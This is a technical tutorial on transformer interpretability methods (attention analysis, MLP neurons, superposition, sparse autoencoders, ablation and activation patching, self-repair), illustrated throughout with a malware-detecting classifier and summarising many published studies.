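Researchers debated whether attention weights explain a model's predictions before transformers became the dominant architecture. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested recurrent networks, which read text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. They reasoned that if attention explained the predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the predictions.

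Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not consistently agree with another measure of word importance, and that changing the weights did not consistently change the output. On movie reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance averaged about 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On a set of newsgroup posts, it was around 0.1. In one negative review, the network attended strongly to "waste". Jain and Wallace constructed different weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the output stayed at 0.01, meaning almost certainly negative. Shuffling the weights at random changed that output by a median of 0.006.

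There were exceptions. When the task was to recognise diabetes from hospital notes, changing the attention weights did change positive predictions, probably because a few words are near-certain evidence of the diagnosis. Attention also agreed much better with the other measures in a simpler network that processed each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network was the problem, because it mixes information from the whole text into each word's vector before attention is applied. The same concern applies to transformers, where attention to the position of `.exe` in a late layer also picks up information from other tokens.

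Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the argument from alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights from the input, using parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights directly, separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained network would produce the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that finding a second possible explanation doesn't invalidate the first.

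"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed several checks. One was to train the network with equal attention weights on all words. On a news dataset, the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, was 0.964 with learned attention and 0.960 with equal weights, so that dataset is of little use for testing whether attention explains anything. On the diabetes task, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

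In another check, they gave the attention weights to a simpler network that couldn't combine information across words. On a diabetes task, the original weights raised this network's F1 score from 0.404 to 0.753, while weights from a network trained to attend differently raised it only to 0.503. The original weights evidently contained information about which words matter. But on a task about types of anaemia, the alternative weights did just as well.

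These checks show that attention can be informative, but they don't establish that a particular weight caused a particular prediction. Later studies of transformers intervened on the heads themselves. Kadem and Zheng (2026) trace this work from 2019 onwards in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. Researchers found that they could remove many heads with little loss of performance, including some with clear patterns, while some heads with obscure patterns were essential. Kadem and Zheng conclude that attention maps are a good source of hypotheses, which then need testing by intervention. Even then, a small effect from removing one head doesn't show that the head is unimportant, because later components can make up part of the loss, an effect called self-repair.

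For transformers, Elhage and colleagues argue that a head's attention pattern and output-value product together describe what it does fairly well when it acts on its own. This description fails when heads compose, as in the induction example. A security analyst who sees a head in a detector attend to `Invoke-WebRequest` should therefore check what the head writes and which earlier heads influenced where it attended.

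### Heads with several functions, functions spread over several heads

Many attention heads do more than one job, even though names like "induction head" suggest a single one. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* that successor heads, which help a model continue from "Monday" to "Tuesday" or from 1 to 2, also take part in forming acronyms, copying and comparing numbers. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports that strengthening certain heads' attention to the relevant words improved several translation models' results for different languages and grammatical problems.

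He et al. suspect that models pack more attention functions into a layer than it has heads. To separate these functions, they trained a replacement for each attention layer in Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B. Each replacement has thousands of small units that can each write in only one direction, and only a few are active at any token. About 25% of the learned units were spread across several original heads. For example, one unit that predicts a repeated "you" drew almost equally on two heads in the same layer of Pythia-160M.

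In Llama-3.1-8B, three units together carried the first number in the prompt "36+62=" to the final position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. A security classifier might combine partial evidence about a script in a similar way, in which case no single unit would match a reason an analyst would recognise.

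A head's contribution to even a single task can depend on which other heads are active. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by an adjustable number between 0 and 1. They left the model unchanged and trained only these numbers, to keep the model's answers accurate while pushing unneeded heads towards zero. They counted a head as helping the task if it stayed on despite this pressure. They repeated the procedure from ten random starting points.

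In Llama-3.1-8B, 68.5% of heads helped with grammar tasks in at least one of the ten runs, but only 1.4% did in all ten. For mathematics, the figures were 75.0% and 25.3%. The model evidently contains many different sets of heads that can do the same task. A head found necessary in one run may therefore be necessary only in combination with the other heads kept in that run.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) gives preliminary evidence of such interactions in a small model. The model's second-layer heads put only about 80% of their attention on the correct token. Sharpening one head's attention while the others stayed active often made the model worse, so the remaining 20% was apparently useful in combination with the other heads.

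The smaller units of He and colleagues are often easier to interpret than whole heads, but using them means replacing an attention layer with a larger one that only approximates its output. For Llama-3.1-8B, each replacement layer has 512 million parameters, compared with 64 million in the original. The units also exist only in the replacement. Heads are part of the deployed detector, so an engineer can switch one off there and measure how the margin changes.

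## MLP layers: processing each token on its own

After attention heads bring information to a token's position, the MLP layer combines and transforms it there, with the same weights at every position. In the standard design it computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $x$ is the normalised stream vector. The matrix $W_1$ produces one number for each neuron. The activation function $\sigma$ then acts on each number separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Finally, $W_2$ turns the results back into a vector of the stream's length.

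If $k_i$ is row $i$ of $W_1$ and $v_i$ is column $i$ of $W_2$, the same calculation is a sum over neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x + b_{1,i})\,v_i + b_2.$$

Each neuron adds its own vector $v_i$ to the stream, scaled by an activation $a_i$ that depends on how well the stream matches the neuron's pattern $k_i$. Direct logit attribution therefore also applies to individual neurons. At the final position, a neuron adds $a_i\,(d \cdot v_i)$ to the decision margin before normalisation.

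The activation function lets a neuron respond to a combination of features. Suppose the stream at `.exe` contains 1 along one direction if the line began with a download command, and 1 along another if the token belongs to a program file. A neuron that adds the two numbers, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU outputs 1 when both numbers are 1, and 0 otherwise. Without the ReLU, each number would affect the output independently of the other.

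Llama uses a gated version, in which each neuron has a second pattern $g_i$ and its activation is $(g_i \cdot x)\,\text{swish}(k_i \cdot x)$, where swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The activation can be negative, which reverses the vector the neuron writes, so a single neuron can raise or lower the margin.

### Neurons as keys and values

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* ("feed-forward layer" is another name for an MLP layer), Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed reading the sum as a memory. They treat the pattern $k_i$ as a key that matches certain inputs, and $v_i$ as the value the layer retrieves when the key matches.

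They tested this on a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most, and graduate students looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as passages ending in "substitutes". In the upper layers, more were about meaning, such as passages about television shows.

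The evidence for the values was weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each $v_i$ by the unembedding matrix and checked whether the top word matched the one that followed the passage that activated the neuron most strongly. The two words almost never matched in the lower ten layers. In the upper layers the match rate reached 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

The key-value formula is exact, but these experiments don't establish what the neurons do. Geva and colleagues didn't change any activations, so their results are correlational. The 25 passages that activate a neuron most strongly also show little about how it behaves at moderate activations, which are far more common. If a neuron responds to several patterns, a short label like "television shows" describes only part of its behaviour.

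### Factual recall and its corrections

To complete "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model needs a fact that isn't in the prompt. The standard account of how models retrieve such facts dates from 2022 and 2023, and *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) is one of its main sources. In this account, MLP layers add facts about the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. Attention heads pass along which kind of fact is needed, here a city, and later heads extract the answer.

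*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) illustrates the enrichment step with the name Michael Jordan. At the token "Jordan", an MLP layer combines the two names into a "Michael Jordan" feature. That feature's output weights then add facts about him to the residual stream.

Much of the evidence came from causal tracing. Researchers add noise to the subject's embeddings so that the model no longer predicts the answer, then restore the original MLP outputs at selected places to see which ones bring the prediction back. In the Space Needle example, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), which gives these figures, notes that researchers usually restore several adjacent layers together, ten in this case. The method can therefore attribute the fact only to a range of layers.

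The same paper found that the layers where tracing locates a fact are often not the best ones to edit to change that fact. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that this varies between two models that fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the correlation between tracing scores and editing success across layers was 0.98. In Dream, it was only 0.33, even though tracing, ablation and a gradient-based method all located recall in the same place.

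*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) corrected the standard account of factual recall, arguing that there is no single retrieval step because several mechanisms each add to the answer's logit. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a refinement of that account. The roles of heads and MLP layers also depend on the model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early MLP layers matter most in GPT-style models, while Qwen-based models rely more on early attention. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that attention heads can in principle recall facts without any MLP layer.

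A security team therefore has to test whether its own detector stores information about `Invoke-WebRequest` in the MLP layers at that command's tokens, rather than assume it does.

### Superposition: why one neuron responds to unrelated things

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the model represents as a direction.

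Suppose a layer has only two neurons but has to represent three properties of a script.

| Property | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads a file | 1 | 0 |
| Prints a document | 0 | 1 |
| Has comments in German | 1 | 1 |

On a graph with one axis per neuron, downloading is an arrow pointing right, printing an arrow pointing up, and German comments a diagonal arrow between them. Neuron 1 responds to both downloads and German comments because both arrows extend to the right. A later neuron can still distinguish the two by subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 and applying ReLU, which gives 1 for a download and 0 for German comments. But a script that downloads one file and prints another activates both neurons, exactly as German comments do. This confusion, called interference, does little harm if the properties rarely occur together.

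Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces have room for many more features. They also found preliminary evidence linking superposition to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a wrong answer.

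Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons don't prove it, because they can also arise in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own neuron.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features are directions shared among many neurons, a researcher can try to learn those directions. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that does this for a vector $h$ from the model, such as an MLP layer's output:

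$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The list $f$ is much longer than $h$, and each entry is the strength of one learned feature. In the original version, training minimises $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second keeps most features at zero for any given token. A transcoder has the same form but predicts the MLP layer's output from its input, so it approximates the layer's computation.

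| Unit | Number per layer in Llama-3.1-8B | In the deployed model? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | 1 | Yes | Combines many functions |
| Neuron | 14,336 | Yes | Often polysemantic |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 32,768 in a public set | No | Reconstruction is approximate |

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compared neurons with features learned by sparse autoencoders. In one test, a language model described each neuron or feature from texts that activated it, then used the description to predict where it would activate in new text. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, autoencoder features scored 0.82 and neurons 0.75. Neurons in a model with random weights scored 0.66, so a large part of either score is weak evidence of what training produced. The autoencoder also captured only 59%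 of the variance in the layer's output.

One of the researchers then inspected 50 units of each kind from Gemma-2-2B without knowing their source, and found no clear pattern in 36 of the neurons, 35 of the autoencoder features and 23 of the transcoder features. Most of the transcoder's advantage came from features that responded to surface patterns, such as a particular word.

About 66% of the transcoder's features had no close counterpart among the layer's neurons. Ye and colleagues couldn't tell whether the transcoder had separated mixed neurons into cleaner parts or produced features that the model doesn't use. The second possibility is more serious for a security team, because an explanation based on such features could be convincing but wrong about the detector.

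### Do learned features beat neurons?

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that ranks methods for finding circuits and also tests whether units correspond to steps in a model's reasoning. For multiple-choice questions, one hypothesised step is working out the position of the correct answer. The test copies the values of the units thought to hold this position from the model's run on one question into its run on another, then checks whether the answer changes as the hypothesis predicts.

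On easy science questions in Llama-3.1-8B, individual entries of the residual stream vector gave the predicted answer 69% of the time, averaged across layers. The figure was 55% for sparse autoencoder features and 74% for directions trained specifically for the hypothesised step. Results on other tasks were broadly similar, and Mueller and colleagues concluded that autoencoder features were no better than neurons.

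However, they use "neuron" for any entry of any hidden vector. The entries in this test came from the residual stream, where the axes have no special meaning, so the result doesn't directly concern MLP neurons. The result does suggest that a team with a specific hypothesis and labelled examples, such as matched pairs of scripts, may do better to train a direction for that hypothesis than to search through ready-made features.

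In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B on four subject-verb agreement tasks, such as choosing "have" over "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". For each task, they ranked units by their estimated effect on 300 pairs of sentences. They then kept the top units, replaced the others with their averages, and measured how much of the original logit difference remained on 40 new pairs.

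About 200 neurons reproduced almost all of it, counting a neuron separately at each token position. Ablating only those neurons did about as much damage as ablating all the neurons. Circuits of autoencoder features needed to be about as large. Results on two Gemma-2 models were similar.

Earlier studies made neurons look worse than autoencoders partly because they used the entries of the MLP layer's output, after $W_2$, instead of the neuron activations. Circuits built from those entries were about 100 times larger than circuits built from neuron activations, probably because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes meaningful, whereas the output is already in the residual stream's arbitrary coordinates. A better method for estimating effects closed the remaining gap between neurons and autoencoders.

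Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 important neurons, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing a single neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

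A small circuit can still be hard to read. One neuron in an agreement circuit was automatically described as responding to scholars' names, but inspection showed that it responded to the end of plural subjects like "Chen and Sandino". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The attention heads also kept running in these tests, so the 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism. Agreement also depends on one grammatical property, while a malware verdict may draw on dozens of clues.

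Neurons are a better starting point than learned features for analysing a security classifier, because they are part of the deployed model and need no extra training. Learned features are still useful for forming hypotheses that would be hard to reach by looking at neurons, as long as the team tests those hypotheses on the original model.

### What a whole-layer result hides

Many studies treat each MLP layer as one component, which leaves only 32 to test in Llama-3.1-8B instead of 458,752 neurons. The main drawback is that opposing effects within a layer cancel. The MLP layer in the earlier direct attribution example had a credit of −0.25. One group of its neurons might add 1.50 in response to a downloaded program, while another subtracts 1.75 in response to signs of routine administration. The layer would look unimportant, yet an attacker could exploit the second group by adding comments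 that resemble an administrator's. Fetterman's PowerShell study reports MLP computation that reverses a malicious signal, but a layer-level result can't show which neurons are responsible.

The top word of a layer's combined output can also differ from the top word of every individual neuron. This happened in at least 68% of cases in Geva and colleagues' model, where between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active at a time.

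Ablating a whole layer also removes neurons that handle grammar or the answer format, not just those that respond to suspicious commands, so a large drop in the margin may reflect general damage. Arora and colleagues found the important neurons spread across the model's layers, so a circuit made of whole layers would have to include many layers for the sake of a few neurons in each. Once a layer looks important, a researcher can use the activations saved from the same run to split the layer's direct contribution by neuron.

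## Ablation and activation patching: testing what drives an output

A researcher can find out what the verdict would have been without a component by rerunning the model with that component's output replaced by a different value, letting the later components respond normally, and measuring the change in the margin. The result depends heavily on the replacement value.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

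Suppose an attention head adds 3.0 to the margin for the download script. It adds 2.0 on average over a large set of scripts, and 1.2 for one benign script. If no later component reacts, the three usual types of ablation lower the margin by different amounts.

| Type | Replacement for the head's output | Question it answers | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | What if the head wrote nothing? | 3.0 |
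| Mean | Its average over many inputs | What if the head wrote nothing specific to this script? | 1.0 |
| Resample | Its output on another input | What if the head had responded as it does to that input? | 1.8 |

Zero ablation removes both the 2.0 that the head adds for a typical script and the 1.0 specific to this one. The rest of the model was trained with the typical part present, so removing it can cause damage that has little to do with the script. Kadem and Zheng trace the zero ablation of heads to Michel and colleagues, who tested all 144 heads of BERT this way in 2019. They describe mean ablation as a later alternative that makes unusual internal values less likely.

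Mean ablation can still insert a vector that the head never writes. For example, if a head writes one vector for half of all scripts and the opposite vector for the other half, its average is zero. Resample ablation always inserts a value that the head produces for some real input, but one input may be unrepresentative, so researchers usually average the results over several.

Zero ablation also tends to disturb the final normalisation more than mean or resample ablation does. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated one head in Pythia-160M and examined the 2% of tokens where it most strongly supported the correct next token. Zero ablation shrank the normalisation divisor on all of these tokens, mean ablation on 98.75% and resample ablation on 90.66%. A smaller divisor enlarges every other component's contribution to the logits, which can partly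 hide the effect of removing the head. For another head in the last layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had supported that token.

### Activation patching in three runs

In activation patching, the replacement comes from a second input that the researcher chooses for comparison. Researchers call the two inputs "clean" and "corrupted". Here the clean input is the malicious download script and the corrupted input is its benign match, so "clean" doesn't mean free of malware.

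1. Run the model on the clean input, save its internal values and record the margin, $m_{\text{clean}}$.
2. Run it on the corrupted input and record the margin, $m_{\text{corr}}$.
3. Run it on the corrupted input again, but overwrite one internal value, such as a head's output, with the saved clean value. Record the margin, $m_{\text{patched}}$.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise the effect by the gap between the first two runs:

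$$E = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corr}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corr}}}.$$

If the three margins are 4, −3 and 0.5, the effect is 3.5 / 7 = 0.5, so the patch closed half the gap. An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean margin. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the value can also fall outside this range, because a patch may overshoot the clean behaviour or push the model the wrong way.

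The researcher repeats the third run for every component of interest. In Llama-3.1-8B, testing each head and MLP layer once takes 1,056 patched runs per pair, and testing each token position separately takes more. Attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients, is much faster.

Activation patching gives more control over what changes than zero or mean ablation does. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" finds components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation of the original prompt finds components that handle the language. Zero ablation would remove both kinds of information.

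### Noising, denoising and the AND and OR cases

The three runs above are used for denoising, which inserts clean values into a corrupted run to see what restores the clean behaviour. Noising inserts corrupted values into a clean run to see what breaks it. The normalised effect for noising is $(m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{patched}})/(m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corr}})$. Resample ablation is noising in which the inserted values often come from a randomly chosen input.

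Heimersheim and Nanda use a three-component circuit to show that the two patching directions can give different results. Components A and B feed into C, and only C affects the output directly. For the download script, A might respond to the download command and B to the program file. Both respond in the clean run and neither does in the corrupted run. Suppose C adds 4 to the margin when its condition holds and nothing otherwise.

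| Rule for C | Denoising A alone restores | Noising A alone removes | Components denoising misses | Components noising misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 0 | 4 | A and B | None |
| A OR B | 4 | 0 | None | A and B |
| A and B add 2 each | 2 | 2 | None | None |

In the AND case, C needs both A and B, so noising A succeeds, but denoising A fails because B is still corrupted. In the OR case, either input is enough to activate C, so denoising A succeeds, but noising A fails because B is still clean. The results for B are the same, and patching C itself always shows the full effect of 4.

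*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts patching for non-experts, describes denoising and interprets an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information is elsewhere. That would be wrong in the AND case, because A does carry relevant information.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, propose running both noising and denoising and comparing the results. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND cases, connections that only denoising finds belong to OR cases, and those that both find are additive. The two methods need comparable cut-offs, because if one is stricter, an additive connection can look like an AND or an OR.

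Real components rarely behave like perfect logic gates, so the size of the disagreement is also informative. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus an interaction term. For component A, before normalising by the gap,

$$\text{interaction} = m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{noised}} - m_{\text{denoised}} + m_{\text{corr}}.$$

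It is 4 in the AND case, −4 in the OR case and 0 in the additive case.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared denoising and noising on a well-known task for GPT-2 Small. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads, including name mover heads, which copy the right name to the final position. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used corrupted sentences with three different names. Denoising one name mover raised the logit difference between the two names by 2.58, more than denoising any other head did, but noising it lowered the difference by only 0.29. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern, with all nine ranking in the top 26 under noising but only one under denoising.

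Across all the heads, the agreement between the two rankings depended on the inputs. The rank correlation was 0.996 for grammar prompts that differed in one word, and about 0.51 for the name task with three new names. On the name task in GPT-2 Medium, it was only 0.15. The choice of patching direction therefore matters less when the paired prompts are closely matched.

A positive interaction doesn't prove that two components form an AND. Two heads that push GPT-2 Small towards the wrong name also had positive interactions, but when the researchers ablated these and other heads in pairs, the pattern didn't fit the AND case.

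### Necessary and sufficient for this pair

Researchers often say that noising finds components necessary for a behaviour and denoising finds components sufficient for it. Whether a component counts as necessary or sufficient depends on how the two inputs differ. The malicious and benign scripts in each of Fetterman's pairs share a suspicious command. A head that detects `Invoke-WebRequest` may write almost the same vector for both, so patching it would have almost no effect, even though the model might judge the malicious script benign if the command were missing.

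Calling a component "sufficient" also assumes that the components before it have already computed its input. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted input is two random words, denoising the neuron alone restores the answer. But the neuron's saved value already depends on the head's copying and on both original words, so this doesn't show that the neuron could do the task alone.

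Changing the pair of sentences can change which components appear in the results. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' noising results for the name task in GPT-2 Small, one induction head ranked second of all 144 heads when the corrupted sentence used three new names. When the corrupted sentence only swapped the two names, none of the four induction heads in the known circuit reached the top 26. The swapped sentence still contained a repeated name, so the test revealed less about how the model detects repetition.

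A patching result should therefore be reported with the pairs it was tested on, as in "necessary for distinguishing these malicious scripts from benign scripts with the same command". Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using pairs with narrow differences to explore what each component tracks, and a wide range of inputs to confirm a proposed circuit.

### Choosing what to measure

Suppose a detector judges 100 malicious scripts correctly, 90 with a margin of 6 and 10 with a margin of 1. Ablating a head lowers every margin by 2.5.

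| Metric | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average decision margin | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Average probability of "malicious" | 97.1% | 89.2% |
| Scripts judged malicious | 100 | 90 |
| Average KL divergence from the original output | 0 | 0.09 |

The average margin falls by 45%, but only 10 verdicts flip. Ablating a second head that lowers every margin by 1.1 would flip the same 10 scripts, so counting flips would make the two heads look equally important. The count depends mostly on how many scripts were close to the threshold. Security teams care about flips because a flipped verdict lets malware through, but the margin is better for comparing components.

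KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In this example, the 10 borderline scripts account for almost 80% of it. KL divergence detects any change in the output, but doesn't show whether the change favours a malicious or benign verdict. In a prompted decoder it usually covers the whole vocabulary, so it also picks up changes in the answer format that don't affect the verdict.

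Probability barely changes near 0%, as well as near 100%, so measuring it in a corrupted run can miss components that work against the correct answer. On the name task with replacement names, Zhang and Nanda detected one of the two heads known to favour the wrong name when they measured probability, and both when they measured the logit difference.

The margin can also mislead in denoising, because it can rise even when a patch restores no useful information. Suppose a patch breaks the model, so that both labels become equally likely. The margin rises from −3 to 0, which gives a normalised effect of 3 / 7, or 0.43. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately and comparing several metrics. They trust the logit difference most when the metrics disagree.

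### Corruption methods in earlier studies

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting the subject of a prompt. One was the random noise used in causal tracing, and the other was replacing the subject with a similar one of the same token length, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". They used 145 pairs of factual prompts with GPT-2 XL and restored the outputs of several neighbouring MLP layers at a time. The effects had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but this peak nearly disappeared with replacement. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they restored.

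They suspected that noise disrupts the model's normal computation. On the name task, one early head helps by signalling that a name has occurred before. With noise, that head appeared to hurt performance, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared. They therefore recommended replacement instead of noise, but they didn't conclude that the noise results were illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, replacement gave more concentrated effects than noise did.

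Heimersheim and Nanda reported that researchers rarely used noise by 2024. Adding noise was also sensitive to the amount used, since slightly less than in the original experiments could let the model recover the right answer.

### Self-repair and backup heads

Self-repair makes an ablated component look less important than it was in the normal run. Suppose the margin for the download script is 4.0, of which one head directly adds 2.0. After a researcher ablates that head, later parts of the model add 1.4 more than before. The margin falls by only 0.6, to 3.4. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the total change minus the change in the head's direct effect:

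$$-0.6 - (-2.0) = 1.4.$$

Several effects could add up to the 1.4. A later head might do the same job and add 0.6. A later MLP layer that normally subtracts part of the first head's contribution might now subtract 0.5 less. The smaller normalisation divisor might enlarge the remaining contributions enough to add another 0.3.

Wang and colleagues first described this in 2022. When they ablated the name movers in GPT-2 Small, other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over part of their function. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model. They ablated one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts, using replacement values from 15 other prompts. The effect was strongest in the middle layers, where later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that the cause was dropout,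 which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation, because their model was trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda then showed that self-repair also occurs for single heads on ordinary text, in models from several families. It varied greatly between tokens, sometimes more than offsetting the ablation, so researchers can't correct an ablation result by a fixed percentage. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimated that the normalisation divisor accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. Part of the rest came from small groups of neurons that normally counteract the ablated head. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair on the name task to the two heads that favour the wrong name.

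Newer evidence suggests that some apparent repair comes from corrections that occur in every run. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other's outputs in five of seven model families, including Llama 3. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing the output often made the next layer write partly in the missing vector's direction, especially early in the model. A small ablation effect could therefore mean that the next layer had nothing left to cancel. This can't be the whole explanation, because the paper found no such pattern in GPT-2, where researchers first observed self-repair.

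Results for groups of heads are even less predictable. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the name circuit in GPT-2 Small lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit helped the model when the circuit was intact but hurt it when the circuit was ablated. Three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were ablated. The name "backup" fits other heads better, including one whose effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 after the name movers were ablated.

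In the download example, 2.0 is the head's direct contribution in the normal run, and 0.6 is how much the margin would fall if that head alone failed. Neither number predicts the effect of an attack, because an attacker who rewrites the script might remove evidence that the backup heads also need. The margin could then fall by much more than 0.6. Ablating heads together can reveal such dependence, but Llama-3.1-8B has 523,776 pairs of heads, so testing every combination is impractical.

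### Can patching create states the model never reaches?

A patched run combines activations from two inputs, and possibly no real input would produce that combination. For example, a head's output might encode that a line downloads a file, while the rest of the residual stream comes from a script with no such line. Later components weren't trained on such contradictions, so their outputs might reveal little about how the model normally works.

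Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use a disc to illustrate how patching can produce values unlike the natural ones. Suppose all the natural vectors for one class lie within a distance of 1 from the centre, including (1, 0) and (0, 1). Copying the first entry of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. They found that three common types of intervention also produced unnatural values in real models. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if the unusual value produces the expected answer through a hidden pathway that the model never normally uses.

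*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested how to detect such cases by planting hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on all the normal test prompts, so the models' answers didn't change. Liu and Chen could tell whether an intervention's result had depended on the pathways by switching them off afterward.

Measuring how unusual the patched value looked was a poor way to identify misleading successes. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures did worse than chance, and a third, Mahalanobis distance, gave inconsistent results. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score AI answers, uses Mahalanobis distance to flag suspicious patches, so its warnings may be unreliable.

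Liu and Chen did better by examining later neurons. They restricted each neuron to its range in normal runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the logit difference disappeared. In the four models without planted pathways, none of the successful patches that copied a whole residual stream vector depended substantially on neurons outside their normal range. For the other standard interventions, the share that did was at most 0.8%.

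This is reassuring for patching between closely matched inputs, but the check worked well only when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. It caught 80% to 94% of misleading successes in that case, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

Trained directions are more worrying than direct copying. When Liu and Chen trained a direction to change the he/she answer in models with planted pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes used those pathways, except when the pathways kept every neuron within its normal range. The trained directions that did well in the MIB benchmark could in principle have a similar problem, because a direction can change an answer even if the model doesn't normally use it. In GPT-2 Small, penalising unusual values in later layers during training cut the share of misleading successes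 from almost 100% to under 5%, but Liu and Chen didn't test the penalty on the larger models.

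## From single components to circuits

Patching a head's output shows how much that output matters, but not which later components use it. To find a circuit, researchers also have to test the connections between components.

### The component graph

Researchers represent the model as a graph whose nodes are the input embeddings, attention heads, MLP layers and final logits. Because components communicate through the residual stream, each node has an edge to every later node that can read its output. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

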